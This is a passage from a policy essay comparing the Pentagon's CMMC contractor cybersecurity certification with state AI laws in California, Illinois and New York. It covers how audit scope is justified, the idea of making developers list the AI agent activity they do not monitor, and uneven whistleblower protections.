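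The Pentagon checks contractors' cybersecurity through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which began to appear in contracts in November 2025. Some contractors may still assess themselves, but many contracts are scheduled to require outside certification from November 2026. Certification lasts three years, and a senior company official must affirm each year that the company still complies. Government assessors assess companies at the most demanding level.

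CMMC would be more likely than any of the AI laws to reveal that an organisation had left out something that should be checked. Before the assessment, a contractor must define which equipment is in scope and be ready to justify why anything it leaves out can't hold protected information. The assessor can challenge that boundary, but would still need independent records to find a server the contractor had forgotten. An AI law could fairly easily adopt a similar rule by requiring developers to list the kinds of AI activity they don't monitor and justify each exclusion to the auditor.

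Both of those false-score cases began with insiders, who may know what an official list leaves out long before an auditor does. The AI laws protect such people unevenly. California protects certain employees but dropped contractors from the bill. Illinois protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices that a group of agents has no monitoring may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, with monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. Davis Wright Tremaine found no whistleblower provisions in New York's law.
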